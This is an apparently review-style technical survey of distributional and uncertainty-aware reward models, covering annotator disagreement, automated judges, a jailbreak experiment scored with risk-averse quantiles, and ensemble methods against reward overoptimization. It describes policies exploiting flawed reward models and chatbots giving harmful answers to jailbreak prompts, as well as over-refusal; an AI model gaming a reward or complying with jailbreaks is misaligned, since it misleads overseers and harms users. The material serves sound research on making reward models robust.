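| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
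|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators call a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Diverging preferences | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Significant preferences both ways | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the reward models were as confident on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Training on all labels lowered confidence by a similar amount in both cases, so it did not help distinguish the divisive pairs. On HelpSteer2, the models' confidence was three or four points lower on pairs where annotators disagreed, a small difference in the right direction.

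The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't force this result, because a model trained on all labels could give two responses nearly equal scores whenever annotators split evenly, making its predicted probability close to 50%. The models apparently didn't learn to recognize such pairs. They did somewhat better with ties, perhaps because two equally good responses often resemble each other, while a long answer and a short one look very different even if they divide people evenly.

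These are 2024 results for one fairly small model. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), Fang, Han and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models trained on the share of annotators preferring each response produce smaller score gaps than models trained on majority labels. They take this to confirm that such models express disagreement by shrinking the gap. But the result would look the same if the gaps shrank on all pairs, whether or not annotators disagreed, as they did on MultiPref.

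### Two models that predict disagreement

Zhang and colleagues then built two distributional reward models. The first predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response, like the 2023 model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, but it learns from the full range of annotators' answers. It treats the difference between two rewards as normal, with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance

σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

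A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the predicted and actual shares of annotators who give each answer.

Suppose A's mean is 1 point higher than B's and ρ is 0. If both standard deviations are 0.25, the model predicts that 84% of annotators slightly prefer A and almost none prefer B. If both are 1, it predicts that 36% significantly prefer A, 28% slightly prefer A, 22% rate the two as tied and 14% prefer B. The fixed cut-offs also set the scale of the rewards, which the 2023 loss leaves arbitrary.

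The correlation ρ accounts for the same person judging both responses. During training, ρ equals the share of annotators who called a tie, multiplied by a constant tuned on separate data. At test time, the model uses only the means and standard deviations. It marks a pair as divisive when the gap between the means is small compared with the standard deviations.

The second model works only on HelpSteer2 because it needs ratings of single responses. It is trained, again with a KL loss, to predict what share of annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5. It uses the predicted probabilities of 1 and 5 to detect divisive responses.

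The paper measures detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of divisive pairs that a detector catches against the share of other pairs that it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen non-divisive pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For ordinary reward models, the paper uses a small gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair as the sign of disagreement.

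| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, KL loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classification over ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

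Accuracy here is how often the response the model ranks first matches an individual annotator's choice, so disagreement among annotators alone keeps it well below 100%. The new models were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, and the best of them improved AUROC by 0.16 on each dataset.

That gain overstates the new model's advantage because the ordinary models did worse than guessing. Reversing the rule, so that a large score gap counts as a sign of disagreement, would give the all-labels Bradley-Terry model an AUROC of 0.56 on MultiPref and reduce the new model's lead to about 0.05. Each test set also contains only about 70 pairs with significant preferences both ways, so the standard error of an AUROC near 0.6 is roughly 0.04. The difference between 0.573 and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 is therefore well within sampling error, while 0.648 is clearly above chance.

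An AUROC of 0.648 is still weak for a filter. If detection scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of non-divisive pairs would catch only about 23% of divisive ones.

The result shows that some disagreement is predictable from text. If disagreement came only from random mistakes that were equally likely on every pair, no detector could score above 0.5 on new pairs. But predictable disagreement does not necessarily reflect different values, because people also make more mistakes on difficult pairs, and a model could learn to recognize difficulty.

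### Automated judges on divided pairs

Many evaluations use a language model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used judging prompt on the same pairs and found that the judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed as when they agreed.

When annotators disagreed and one response complied with a request while the other refused, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to responses that asked for clarification. A model designed to refuse or ask for clarification in such cases will therefore score worse, even if many users approve of that behavior.

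Zhang and colleagues used their classification model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests that uses an automated judge. They ranked the prompts by predicted divisiveness and read the top 50. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. Eight more prompts were ambiguous. In six of those, a model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred another response in five. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. Even a weak detector can help with this if people check the prompts it flags.

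### Training on the distribution of labels

Since 2025, researchers have trained judges to predict how people's opinions will split. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) separates the goal of predicting higher uncertainty on items where people disagree more from the goal of accurately predicting the shares of people holding each opinion. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier work that found language models generally poor at predicting disagreement.

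In October 2025, Li, Li and colleagues, in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two open models with 7 and 9 billion parameters to state the probability that response B is preferred to response A. One method, supervised fine-tuning, used 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. The other, reinforcement learning, used 50,000 prompts with one label each and a reward of

1 − (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the label favours B and 0 if it favours A. This reward makes honesty the best policy. If 70% of people prefer B, a judge that answers 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, compared with 0.75 for answering 0.5 and 0.70 for answering 1. Single labels are therefore enough in principle, because the judge sees many similar cases.

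For the larger model, Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error between the predicted probability and the share of ten votes was 0.116 when the researchers read the probability from the untrained model's outputs. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.097 and reinforcement learning to 0.076. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its wider range of prompts, but the training method differed as well as the data. The order of the responses also affected the trained judge less. It gave the same verdict after a swap 89% of the time, up from 80% before training.

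An error of 0.076 still corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, and sampling noise from ten votes explains at most a third of the squared error. Temperature scaling, a far simpler correction that divides the untrained model's outputs by one fitted number, achieved much of the same improvement. It reduced the error to 0.084, which was better than supervised fine-tuning. However, it can't change which response the judge favours, whereas reinforcement learning raised agreement with the majority from 81% to 87%.

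Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model prompted with randomly chosen personas, produced the labels in this experiment, so the judge learned how one model's simulated opinions vary. In a separate test on human labels, the version of the judge trained with reinforcement learning matched the majority of three annotators 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That test didn't measure whether the judge's probabilities matched how human opinions were split.

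*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) also finds, using human labels, that a simple correction to a model's outputs achieves most of the improvement in predicting how annotators disagree. Five annotators rated the severity of cyberbullying in each comment. A model trained on majority labels had a Brier score of 0.294, which measures the squared error between its predictions and the share of annotators who chose each rating. Adjusting its outputs with a 12-parameter formula fitted to those shares lowered the score to 0.144. Training the model on the shares as well as adjusting its outputs lowered the score only slightly further, to 0.137. A formula fitted to majority labels instead of the shares gave a score of 0.182.

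The model's predictions must therefore have already roughly separated ambiguous comments from clear ones, and mainly needed their confidence corrected. Disagreement looks harder to predict for chat preferences. In *Diverging Preferences*, the Bradley-Terry models' score gaps did little to distinguish divisive pairs from the rest, and rescaling the gaps couldn't raise the AUROC, which depends only on their order.

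In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language-model judges with a KL loss on several kinds of human labels. During training, they made small worst-case changes to the label shares to keep the judges from overfitting to a few annotators' opinions. On SNLI, where five annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, a 7-billion-parameter judge's divergence from the human shares was 0.31, compared with 0.72 after training on the most common label, with almost no change in accuracy.

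On MT-Bench, which contains human preferences between chatbot answers, the divergence fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. Training with the KL loss but without the worst-case changes left it at 0.83, so the judge seems to have learned to be more cautious rather than to identify which answers divide people. This may be because many MT-Bench comparisons have few annotators, sometimes just one. Chen and colleagues list the scarcity of data with several labels per item as a main limitation.

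Fang and colleagues trained reward models on the share of annotators who preferred each response in MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, a dataset whose preferences come from AI models. A mean-and-variance model was about as accurate as Bradley-Terry on a standard test (73% against 72% after training on MultiPref). So predicting a variance does not in itself cause the near-chance accuracy that the 2023 loss showed in the earlier comparison. But the predicted standard deviations were strongly correlated with the predicted means, so they added little separate information.

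Their remedy adds two labels for each response, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If z₁ and z₂ are the standard normal quantiles of the two probabilities of exceeding the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

If 84% of judgements put a response above −1 and 50% put it above 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. If 98% put it above −1 instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 1.

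The extra labels raised accuracy on the same test to between 78% and 82% and weakened the correlation between mean and standard deviation. However, these labels came from an existing reward model or an AI judge, which gave each response a single score, so they don't measure how people differ. The gain may also come mostly from the extra supervision, which the Bradley-Terry models didn't receive.

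Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies, with another reward model as the gold standard. Under PPO, quality fell rapidly with both the plain mean-and-variance model and Bradley-Terry trained on majority labels. They report no such fall when Bradley-Terry, which has no variance output, was trained on the share of annotators who preferred each response.

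## Held-out tests of distributional reward models

In a held-out test, researchers give a reward model pairs of responses that it did not see in training and count how often it ranks the better one first. The test takes little compute because nobody trains a policy on the scores. It can show whether a lower quantile ranks responses better than a mean does, but not how accurate the scores remain once a policy starts to exploit them.

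### The jailbreak experiment

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot that would normally refuse. In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt showed that many jailbreaks exploit conflicts between the chatbot's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues treated this as a problem of hidden context. A reward model trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, with nothing to indicate which is which, may score a harmful answer highly because it is so helpful. A distributional model might assign the same answer a wide spread of scores, in which case using a lower quantile would penalize it.

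To test this, they took ChatGPT's and Claude's responses to the jailbreak prompts that Wei and colleagues collected. They kept the prompts on which one chatbot answered safely and the other harmfully, which left 187 pairs of responses. They trained several reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and counted how often each scored the harmful response higher. They also measured helpfulness accuracy, or how often a reward model agreed with human annotators on a separate set of helpfulness comparisons.

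| Reward model | Training labels | Score used | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
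| Categorical | Both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ordinary model trained only on harmlessness labels almost never scored the harmful response higher, but it was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response. The ordinary model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 47 of the 187 pairs.

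Both distributional models did slightly worse than that when they ranked responses by mean reward. The categorical model preferred the harmful response in 60 pairs when it used the mean, but in only 25 when it used the 0.01 quantile. The improvement therefore came from the risk-averse score.

The drop from 47 pairs to 25 is probably not chance. Both models ranked the same pairs, so the uncertainty depends on how much their mistakes overlap, which Siththaranjan and colleagues don't report. Even with no overlap, the difference would be about 2.6 standard errors. The mean-and-variance model's quantile made only 9 fewer mistakes than the ordinary model, which could easily be chance. These calculations treat the pairs as independent, so they understate the uncertainty if many pairs use the same jailbreak technique.

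Siththaranjan and colleagues say that using the quantile does not hurt accuracy on harmless prompts. This is true relative to the categorical model's own mean, but the categorical model is two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model. That gap is about a ninth of the ordinary model's improvement over guessing, which gives 50% accuracy, in judging helpfulness.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show one pair from their test in which the mean-and-variance model gives the harmful response a higher mean but also a wider spread, so the safe response has the higher quantile.

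The harmful response probably has the wider spread because most responses are harmless. A refusal also scores differently on the two criteria, but it is poor on helpfulness and only typical on harmlessness, whereas a detailed harmful answer is near the top on helpfulness and near the bottom on harmlessness.

Siththaranjan and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the 0.01 quantile for the categorical model or how they handled ties. The model has only ten possible values, so a strict 0.01 quantile would be the lowest value for every response with at least 1% of its probability assigned to that value. Many pairs could then be tied, and a tie doesn't count as preferring the harmful response. Ties can't have been common on the helpfulness comparisons, where they would have lowered accuracy, but they might have been more common on the jailbreak pairs.

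### A conflict built into the data

The experiment did not work with the original labels. In the HH-RLHF dataset, most helpfulness prompts are ordinary requests, while most harmlessness prompts are attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. Reward models trained on both parts could infer from the prompt which criterion applied, so the context was not really hidden. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion.

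This makes the experiment a cleaner test of the mechanism but weaker evidence about how well the method works in practice. An ordinary reward model trained on the original labels apparently already judged responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness, which is what most developers would want. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't give that model's rate on the jailbreak pairs. If it was below 13.4%, using the quantile solved a problem that the relabelling had created. The rate may well have been higher, since jailbreak prompts often disguise what they ask for and could mislead a model that infers the criterion from the prompt.

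The tests also lack a comparison with the summed scores of two separate reward models, one for each criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this approach requires a record of which criterion produced each label, which often doesn't exist, for example when annotators interpret the same instructions differently. This dataset did have that record, and the comparison would have shown how much a developer loses by relying on a quantile when the context is missing.

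The new labels were also noisy. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotator, the two agreed on 63% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this is similar to the agreement between researchers and annotators when Anthropic collected the data. If GPT-3.5 and the annotators made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Some of the spread that the distributional models learned probably came from these mistakes rather than from the conflict between criteria.

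The test also can't detect excessive caution. The safe response is the right choice in all 187 pairs, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get a perfect score. Helpfulness accuracy would reveal a bias as strong as that of the model trained only on harmlessness labels, but it might miss a moderate one. A better check would use harmless requests that sound dangerous. In principle, scoring by a low quantile should also lower the reward for needless refusals, because it gives weight to whichever criterion the response does worst on. In practice, this depends on how well the model has learned the spread of scores for refusals.

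The chatbots and reward models in this experiment date from 2023, but Fang and colleagues' 2026 results also suggest that a reward model can predict a variance without becoming less accurate.

### Can r² detect hidden context?

The combined labels gave a lower r² than either the helpfulness or the harmlessness labels alone. With the mean-and-variance model, Siththaranjan and colleagues found an r² of 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the combined labels. With the categorical model, the values were 0.53 and 0.41.

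However, no particular value of r² indicates hidden context. A value of 0.53 came from a single criterion in one construction and from two conflicting criteria in the other. The researchers could detect the fall in r² only by comparing the combined dataset with its parts, whereas a developer who suspects hidden context usually has only the combined dataset.

A developer could still split the data by a recorded variable, such as the annotator's country or the version of the instructions, and train a model on each part. If r² is clearly higher within the parts than in the whole, the variable probably affects the labels. This method can only check variables the developer already knows about.

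The training schedule may have exaggerated the difference. To keep the number of training steps similar, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained the single-criterion models on their data twice and the combined models once. A second pass over the same comparisons can make the labels look more predictable than they are, which would raise r² for the single-criterion models. The extra pass is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but training both kinds of model for the same number of passes would show how much it contributes.

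### Many reward functions instead of one distribution

Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, applied a different method, POPL, to the jailbreak test. POPL produces a set of reward functions, each of which gives every response a single score. Ideally, every group of like-minded annotators agrees with at least one function in the set, although POPL has no information about who belongs to which group.

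POPL starts from the ordinary reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained and changes only its final layer. It keeps a population of 1,000 candidate layers and improves them by a kind of artificial evolution. To choose each member of the next generation, it does the following:

1. Put the human comparisons in a random order.
2. Go through them one by one, dropping every candidate that ranks the pair wrongly. If all the remaining candidates rank it wrongly, skip that comparison.
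3. Stop when one candidate is left or the comparisons run out, and copy a survivor into the next generation.

The method then adds small random changes to the new population and starts again.

Comparisons early in the order matter most. If several harmlessness comparisons come first, the survivor will probably favour harmlessness, and the procedure will skip helpfulness comparisons that no remaining candidate satisfies. A different order may produce a survivor that favours helpfulness. The population therefore keeps functions with different priorities, whereas ordinary training would fit a single compromise.

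After 100 generations, Boldi and colleagues sampled 100 functions and rated each response by the mean or the 10th percentile of its scores under those functions. They ran the same procedure with Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (B-REx), which samples final layers that are plausible given the comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model.

| Method | Score used | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
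|---|---|---|---|
| POPL | Mean | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL | 10th percentile | 15.0% | 65.7% |
| B-REx | Mean | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| B-REx | 10th percentile | 27.8% | 50.4% |

POPL's mean did much better than the mean of either distributional model, and better than the ordinary model's score. With a risk-averse score, POPL did about as well as the categorical model. Its 15.0% corresponds to 28 of 187 pairs, compared with 25 for the categorical model's quantile, a difference too small to mean much.

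POPL's mean may have done well partly because of differences in scale between the reward functions. Boldi and colleagues subtract the median reward to make scores comparable, but they don't mention rescaling the functions. A function whose scores vary more has a larger effect on the mean. If the functions that favour harmlessness had larger score differences, the mean would lean towards harmlessness without any explicit risk aversion.

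The paper's figures for the ordinary and distributional models match those from the 2023 experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues to the last decimal. Boldi and colleagues appear to have copied them and added results for two more methods. The paper does not replicate the experiment, so the 13.4% figure still comes only from the original run.

In the B-REx rows, the spread reflects epistemic uncertainty about a single reward function that is supposed to fit every label. Using the 10th percentile changed the result on just one jailbreak pair and reduced helpfulness accuracy to chance. One might expect this from penalizing a spread unrelated to the conflict between criteria. However, this is only one configuration, and accuracy that low may also mean that the sampling worked poorly with so many weights.

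A set of complete reward functions preserves information about whether the same people who prefer A to B also prefer B to C, which separate distributions lose. Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes no difference when judging the risk of a single response. It matters for sequences of actions, where steps that are each acceptable on their own could all go against the same group.

### A quantile model on RewardBench

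RewardBench is a 2024 benchmark of response pairs in which one response is labeled the winner. Dorka used it to test QRM, the quantile regression model with 19 attributes. The closest comparison is ArmoRM, another 2024 reward model. It also predicts separate attributes and combines them with a gating network, but it gives each attribute a single value. Both models have 8 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
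|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry backbone of QRM | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 83.6 |
| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| QRM | 97.2 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 98.0 | 91.2 |

Dorka suggests that QRM did slightly better than ArmoRM because it handles conflicting annotations better, but a 0.4-point gap is weak evidence for this. QRM was ahead in three categories but 1.1 points behind on safety, and Dorka gives no results from repeated training runs. If Chat Hard had 500 pairs, an accuracy of 78% would have a standard error of nearly two points, which is larger than QRM's lead in that category.

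Even if QRM's lead is real, it may have nothing to do with disagreement. QRM's score is the average of its 19 quantiles, which is less sensitive to extreme labels than a mean fitted by squared error, so QRM might do better only because a few bad labels affect it less. To isolate the effect of quantile regression, a researcher would train otherwise identical models with each loss, using several random seeds.

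The larger gap between QRM and its backbone isn't evidence for distributions either, because ArmoRM improves on the backbone by nearly as much using single values. Most of the improvement presumably comes from what the two models share, including the attribute labels and the gating network. The overall scores also slightly overstate the gap. For QRM and ArmoRM, the overall score is the plain average of the four categories, but the backbone's average over those categories is 84.7, not the published 83.6. The published figure may include a fifth category that Dorka left out of the comparison because of flaws in its data.

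RewardBench is poorly suited to testing what a distribution adds. Each pair has one correct answer, so a model gets no credit for recognizing that people would disagree. Dorka also ranked the responses by the mean, which ignores the spread. Dorka makes a similar point and expects the main benefit to come from later uses of the distribution, such as risk-averse training. Ranking the same pairs by a lower quantile would be more informative, because it would show whether the safety score rises and how the other three scores change.

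### Comparing estimates of epistemic uncertainty

The jailbreak experiment and QRM deal with variation in the labels. *RewardUQ*, released in February 2026, instead compares four methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty: an ensemble of small heads on frozen features, a LoRA ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian last layer. Most earlier studies used a single method and checked only how it affected a later task.

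The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons for training, and tested it on RewardBench. They repeated the training with two other datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They started from general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which other researchers had built from Qwen 3 using about 26 million comparisons.

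Each method gives a response a reward r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu. (Here β is just a scaling factor, unrelated to the KL penalty.) A prediction about a pair counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Writing T and F for the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF for the confident ones among them, the ranking score is

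CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

The researchers set α to 0.2. At α = 0, the score depends only on how confidence differs between correct and incorrect predictions, regardless of how many are correct. At α = 1, the score is the share of all pairs predicted confidently and correctly minus the share predicted confidently and incorrectly.

Take three hypothetical models, each tested on 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Correct | Confident and correct | Confident and incorrect | Ranking score |
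|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 600 | 60 | 0.55 |
| B | 700 | 560 | 45 | 0.63 |
| C | 800 | 800 | 200 | 0.40 |

Model C is as accurate as model A but always confident, so it scores lower than A. Model B scores higher than both despite making 100 more mistakes, because it is rarely confident when it is wrong. This ranking may suit a developer who plans to discard uncertain scores, but not one who will use every score. The researchers acknowledge that any single number involves such trade-offs.

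They also measured calibration. To compute the expected calibration error, they sorted predictions into groups by predicted probability and compared each group's average with the observed frequency. If responses with a predicted 80% chance of winning actually win 70% of the time, the error for that group is 10 points. They computed a separate error for the bounds on the probability, which is above zero only when the observed frequency falls outside them. In the same group, this error is 5 points if the lower bound averages 75% and zero if it averages 60%.

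Very wide bounds therefore always pass this check. A model that bounded every probability between 0% and 100% would have no error, but its bounds would be useless. The ranking score offsets this because a model that is never confident scores zero.

The intervals measure uncertainty about each response's score separately, so the intervals for two responses may overlap even when the difference between the two scores is the same for every member of an ensemble. Centring the scores in training reduces this problem but doesn't necessarily remove it.

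The Bayesian last layer had the best ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The researchers concluded that the size and starting point of the language model mattered most. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased, which they attributed to larger models being more overconfident.

The choice of starting model also affected which method worked best. The Bayesian last layer and the ensemble of heads leave the language model's features unchanged, so they benefited greatly from starting with a Skywork reward model. Starting from a general Qwen 3 model, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, which can adapt the features. Most earlier studies started from general models, and the researchers think many would have had better results with a model already tuned for scoring. They tested the two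 more compute-intensive methods only on models with up to 4 billion parameters, so the comparison is incomplete at larger sizes.

Starting from a Skywork model also changes what the uncertainty means. The Bayesian formula includes only the comparisons used to fit the last layer, not the 26 million used to learn the features that layer takes as input.

Calibration varied less than the ranking score. In the two sizes of Qwen 3 examined closely (0.6 and 4 billion parameters), all the methods had a calibration error below 10 points and an error for the bounds below 1 point. Smaller models made more predictions near 50%, and their confident predictions were often slightly too confident.

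*RewardUQ* assumes that one true reward function lies behind all the labels and that any remaining randomness follows the Bradley-Terry model. It therefore doesn't test whether any of these methods represents disagreement, and it leaves out the mean-and-variance models. Its results don't show whether those models would do better or worse.

The researchers also chose not to train policies, because the results would depend on the training algorithm as well as on the uncertainty estimates. This makes the comparison between methods cleaner but leaves open whether a higher ranking score leads to less overoptimization. The responses in RewardBench were not selected for high scores from the reward model under test, so an uncertainty estimate can be well calibrated over the whole benchmark and still be far too narrow on the few responses that a policy learns to exploit.

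## Controlled experiments with a stand-in for true quality

The surest way to test whether a cautious score still tracks quality under optimization is to optimize against it, then check the results with something more reliable than the reward model. This can be a separate AI judge, a set of questions with known answers, or a larger "gold" reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### Five reward models instead of one

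*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the proxy-gold design with ensembles. The gold model, which had 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. It came from AlpacaFarm, a public framework for simulating human feedback. The proxies, built from the open Pythia language models, had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same data, which differed only in the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

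The researchers ran the experiment once with the gold model's labels and once after flipping a random 25% of them to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Two annotators who each independently mislabel 25% of pairs would agree on 62.5% of them, which is within the 60% to 75% typical of human preference data. But random flips resemble carelessness more than divided opinion, so the experiment tests protection against reward model errors and provides little evidence about representing disagreement.

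Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking their mean, their minimum (the worst case), or the mean minus λ times the variance. For best-of-n, they sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the average for single proxies when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The ensembles' gold score declined only when they used the mean and the labels were noisy.

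The clean-label result is weaker than it sounds, because Coste and colleagues found it hard to produce overoptimization with best-of-n unless they added noise. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because reward scores have no natural zero and adding a constant to every gold score would change the percentages. Win rates don't have this problem, so the table shows how often the gold model scored the ensemble's response higher than a single proxy's, with 25% label noise.

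| Optimization | Proxy size | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The 75% improvement thus corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. For best-of-n, most of the benefit came from averaging, and the penalty added 0.4 to 3.6 points. For PPO, the penalty added 7 or 8 points, and averaging alone barely helped with the smallest proxies. The PPO figures are less certain because the win rate had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points across the single proxies the ensemble was compared with.

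Without a KL penalty, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization under PPO but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped the gold score from declining and barely lowered its final value. A single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. With the smaller penalty, the ensembles' gold scores also stayed near their peak when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000.

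The spread of the five scores suggests why the variance penalty helped. With noisy labels, the variance grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy trained on the mean, but only to about 1.2 times when it trained with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. Training on the mean had evidently moved the policy towards responses on which the proxies disagreed. The initial variance was also much higher with noisy labels.

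Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well, and the win rates above come from runs with λ = 0.5. The default that Hahami and colleagues later derived, λ = 1/(2β), would be 50 at a KL penalty of β = 0.01, a hundred times larger, so the success of the variance penalty in these runs is not evidence for that default. Increasing the ensemble from three members to four noticeably improved results, but adding a fifth helped little.

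### Reward models that agree until optimization starts

The single proxies differed in how badly they overoptimized, and their results on held-out comparisons did not predict which would overoptimize. Under best-of-n, the proxy with the highest held-out loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a Google paper that appeared two months after the one by Coste and colleagues, examines this problem in detail. The paper calls it underspecification, meaning that training determines how well a reward model does on familiar responses but leaves its scores for unfamiliar ones partly to chance.

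They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, with a different seed each time, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and writing summaries that are consistent with the source document.

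The 25 largest reward models were similarly accurate on held-out Reddit comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one only 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% of the time if they didn't. Random picks would match less than 2% of the time.

Part of each reward model's apparent improvement existed only in its own scores. On average, a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave the top-ranked of 64 summaries a score 2.2 points higher than a random summary's. The gain was 2.0 points, about a tenth smaller, when scored by reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.7 points, about a quarter smaller, when scored by those with different pretraining seeds.

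Reward models that share a pretraining seed start with the same internal features. If those features make some accidental cue easy to learn, the models will probably all learn it during fine-tuning, whatever the fine-tuning seed. Reward models with different pretraining have somewhat different features, so their mistakes differ more and partly cancel when their scores are averaged.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five reward models. They used best-of-64 selection on the Reddit task and measured how often a larger T5 reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the unoptimized policy. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, this happened 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for the mean score across five fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% for the mean across five pretraining seeds. Using the minimum of the five scores instead of the mean lowered the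 last figure to 88.3%, but with the smallest reward models, the cautious rules were slightly better than the mean. Hahami and colleagues point out that the minimum discards everything else in the distribution, which is harmful when an ensemble is small or its members are highly correlated.

The difference was much larger in reinforcement learning, where the policy can change more. The next table gives the larger model's average score for dialogue policies trained on the mean score of the smallest reward models.

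| Reward used in training | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Halving the KL penalty lowered quality in all three cases, but much less with five pretraining seeds. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean had no consistent effect. At the lower KL penalty, it raised the score from 0.04 to 0.24 with five fine-tuning seeds but reduced it from 1.22 to 0.64 with five pretraining seeds. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, halving the KL penalty improved the score in every case, so optimization had not yet reached the point where quality declines.

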